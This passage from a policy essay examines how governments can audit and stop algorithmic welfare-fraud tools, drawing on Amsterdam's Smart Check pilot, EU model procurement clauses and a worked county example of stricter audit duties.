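The pilot succeeded as a test of whether a government would stop a flawed system. The city measured bias before and during live use, limited how long the pilot ran and left the final decision to someone outside the development team. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Repaying and compensating DUO's students should cost about €141 million, including administration, although DUO's checks covered many more people over a much longer period.

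The stopping rule was weaker, because no one can be certain from 1,600 applications that a model doesn't discriminate. The decision therefore depended on the alderman's judgment. The city could have stated in advance how large a gap it would accept and how many cases it needed to measure one.

Critics also questioned whether the city should have run the pilot at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, suggested that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents. The Participation Council had told the city to stop 20 months before it did. The people the model wrongly flagged during the pilot faced real investigations.

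However, the project also revealed bias among caseworkers, which the city might not otherwise have measured. When Amsterdam ended the pilot of its flawed model, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times, and so far it has not fixed the flaws in the process the model was supposed to improve.

The public record is also misleading. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. Officials in another city could read the entry without learning why Amsterdam stopped using it.

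### Contracts that allow an audit

Amsterdam could run these tests because it had built the model itself. An agency that buys software needs similar powers in its contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contains wording that public buyers can copy. It is a voluntary working document, not an official position of the Commission.

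The clauses require a system that records its operations automatically and has a stop button or similar control. The supplier keeps any logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends. The buyer can order an audit once a year or after a "substantial modification", and the supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer can publish the conclusions.

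The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for taking part, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the rules. This gives the supplier some protection against needless audits, but a small agency may struggle to afford even a justified one.

The clauses also have gaps. Real-time access to logs is optional, and so is a duty to provide the source code when the agency needs to explain a decision. The buyer has to specify the required level of accuracy, and vague wording may make a breach hard to prove. If the supplier defaults, the buyer can take action under the contract but doesn't have to stop using the system.

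Buyers can also choose the wrong template. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that only the version for high-risk systems contains detailed audit terms and provisions for a public register. A lighter version covers other systems. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells warned that a buyer who started from the light version of the 2023 edition, unaware of the other, could leave out important protections.

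The evidence for contract terms is indirect. US cities whose reviewers could block a purchase sometimes refused products when vendors would not provide information. The Dutch passport photo system failed its audit partly because the agency had no clear agreement with its supplier. Neither example shows that adding these terms leads to better decisions about people.

### Audits after a change

A yearly audit can miss an update made the following week. Caputo would require agencies to follow a new legal procedure when an update effectively changes the rule they apply. In the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) proposes contract terms covering updates, expiry dates and fresh approval. Mushkani's experiments were about how residents judge streets, so they don't test these terms.

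It is hard to decide which changes count. Under the European Commission's clauses, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But it may take a test to find out whether compliance is affected, and a supplier who assumes an update is harmless might never tell the buyer about it. A simpler rule would require notice of every change to the model, its data or its cutoff. The agency would then rerun a fixed set of test cases and would need a full audit only if the results changed noticeably.

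Even this would miss some problems. Results at Barcelona's employment service shifted without any recorded attempt to change them, and Smart Check behaved differently when new people applied. Agencies therefore also need regular audits and routine monitoring. Rerunning test cases takes little work once the agency has collected them, but following up each notice still takes staff time.

### Penalties for refusal, and audits the public can start

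GAO's experience with DOGE shows that a legal right to records may not be enough. A law could fine an agency that refused access, or suspend its system until it cooperated. Suspension is probably the better penalty, because the agency would lose the use of the software instead of money meant for claimants. But the threat of suspension could be disproportionate in a genuine legal dispute over a few documents, so a court would have to decide quickly. The costs would mostly be legal. There is no good example of such a penalty being applied to an agency's algorithm.

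Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that checked 45 federal AI requirements against public records and could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40% of them. Agencies may have met others without publishing proof. The figure therefore shows how hard compliance is to check, but it isn't evidence that penalties would improve compliance.

Affected people could also have a right to start an audit, instead of relying on officials to enforce the duty. If enough claimants reported similar problems, an independent auditor would have to investigate or publish its reasons for refusing. Claimants often see a pattern of errors before an auditor does. Complaints prompted the Ombudsman to examine Robodebt, although that inquiry failed to stop the scheme.

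One objection is that well-organized groups could use up an auditor's budget while people who don't know about the software never complain. Telling everyone when software has affected their case would help with the second problem. The auditor could also keep part of its budget for systems that attract no complaints.

### How a county could write a better audit duty

Imagine a county that receives 1,000 benefit claims a month and rents a fraud score from a vendor. A state law, modeled loosely on New York's repealed text, gives the county this duty:

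> A county that uses an automated decision system shall assess it at least every two years and before any material change. The assessment shall test for accuracy and bias. If it finds bias, the county shall stop using the system.

In January 2027, the score flags 60 claims, of which 20 turn out to be fraudulent. The county completes its assessment and finds no problem. In July the vendor updates the score without telling anyone, and it starts flagging 110 claims a month, of which only 22 are fraudulent. The number of honest people it flags rises from 40 to 88 a month.

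The law requires an assessment before a material change, but the county doesn't know about this one. Its next regular assessment is due in January 2029, 18 months after the update.

Extra honest people flagged = 48 × 18 = 864

Even then, the law might not stop the county from using the system. It covers bias but sets no limit on wrong flags, so the county could keep using a score that produced many of them, as long as it did so equally across groups. The county could prevent most of these problems with more precise clauses.

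| Original duty | Problem | New clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess each system the county uses | Nobody may list a score that arrives as an add-on | The finance office compares the inventory with contracts, card payments and software renewals twice a year and questions each department |
| Assess it every two years and before a material change | The vendor may not announce a change | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change, and the county reruns its test cases before accepting it. An outside auditor examines the system every year |
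| Test for accuracy and bias | The law sets no limits, and the vendor may hold the records | At least one flag in four must be correct. No group's share of wrongly flagged people may exceed 1.25 times the overall share. The vendor provides all the logs the auditor needs |
| No penalty for withholding records | The auditor may wait for months | If the county or vendor withholds records for 30 days, the county suspends the score unless a court allows more time |
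| Stop if the assessment finds bias | The department judges its own system | If the score misses a limit for two months in a row, the county's chief executive suspends it within ten days. Use resumes only after the auditor confirms the repair |
| Nothing on past decisions | People who wrongly lost benefits may never appeal | The county reviews every refusal that followed a flag since the score last met the limits |
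| Nothing on complaints | Claimants must wait for the next assessment | The county tells people when the score flagged them. If 25 of them report similar problems, the state auditor investigates or explains why not |

Only one in five flags is correct after the update, so the score misses the limit in July and August. By the end of August, the new version has flagged 96 more honest people than the old version would have. The county suspends the score in early September and goes back to checking claims by hand.

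New York's law required agencies to stop using both a biased tool and "any information produced using such tool". Read literally, this could prevent a county from using old scores to find the people it had harmed. The new rules should therefore ban using those scores against claimants but require the county to keep them for the review.

The numerical limits in the table are invented, and the elected county board would have to choose its own. The board would also need to set a minimum number of cases, since one or two mistakes could push a small group over the limit.

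### Delay, small budgets and reluctant vendors

Notice periods and tests delay useful changes as well as harmful ones. A vendor might need to fix a security flaw within hours, for example, so the county should let it install urgent fixes immediately and test them afterward. The Manhattan Institute points to a UK trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day with an AI assistant. But a law could exempt assistants that play no part in decisions about individuals and keep the stricter rules for tools such as fraud scores.

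Cost and staffing are more serious problems for small agencies. Amsterdam had its own data scientists and spent around half a million euros, which many counties could not afford. A state could test each vendor's product once for all the counties that rent it, leaving each county to check only its own data, score cutoff and staff decisions. Combining results from several counties would also make it easier to detect gaps affecting small groups. A county that still couldn't afford these checks would have a good reason not to rent the product.

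Some vendors may refuse to bid on contracts that give auditors access, though there is little evidence on how often this would happen. A single county could easily lose its only bidder, while a vendor would find it harder to turn down a whole state. The county could accept confidentiality rules and let auditors inspect sensitive material in a secure facility. If no vendor would agree even then, the county would have to do without the product or accept a system it could not check.

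### Systems that agencies should not buy

Some critics consider audits the wrong response to certain systems. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised Amsterdam, argued that Smart Check's problems were impossible to fix. Balancing results by nationality could still disadvantage migrant women, and correcting that could still disadvantage migrant women in particular neighborhoods. De Zwart also objected to using people's past behavior to predict what they would do. De Zwart opposed any public-sector use of AI for decisions about people's lives, as did Amnesty International and some welfare recipients.

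Rejecting a system before it is used could prevent harm that an audit would only measure. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have examined the categories in Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and identified its bias before using it. Such a review can justify rejecting a system, but it isn't enough to approve one. Amsterdam's developers removed several sensitive categories from their model, and it still produced unequal results.

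The strongest argument against banning all government algorithms is that people discriminate too. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased, and without Smart Check they continued to choose whom to investigate. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023), the city government, also argued that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, citing the cars that scan license plates to check for paid parking. That is a good reason to reject a complete ban, but it doesn't justify scoring welfare applicants, who have much more to lose from a mistake.

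The nonprofit Algorithm Audit takes a middle position. It would allow governments to profile welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without using protected characteristics such as gender.

One way to decide is to ask whether the agency's use of a system would be acceptable if it worked exactly as intended. If the purpose is unlawful or the intrusion is out of proportion to the benefit, better accuracy won't help, and the agency should not buy the system. If the objection is mainly that the system makes too many mistakes, a limited trial with a clear stopping rule can test that. The Participation Council made both kinds of objection to Smart Check, and the pilot could test only the one about mistakes.

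A ban on one use of an algorithm can also leave other uses open. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If it made a mistake, someone might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
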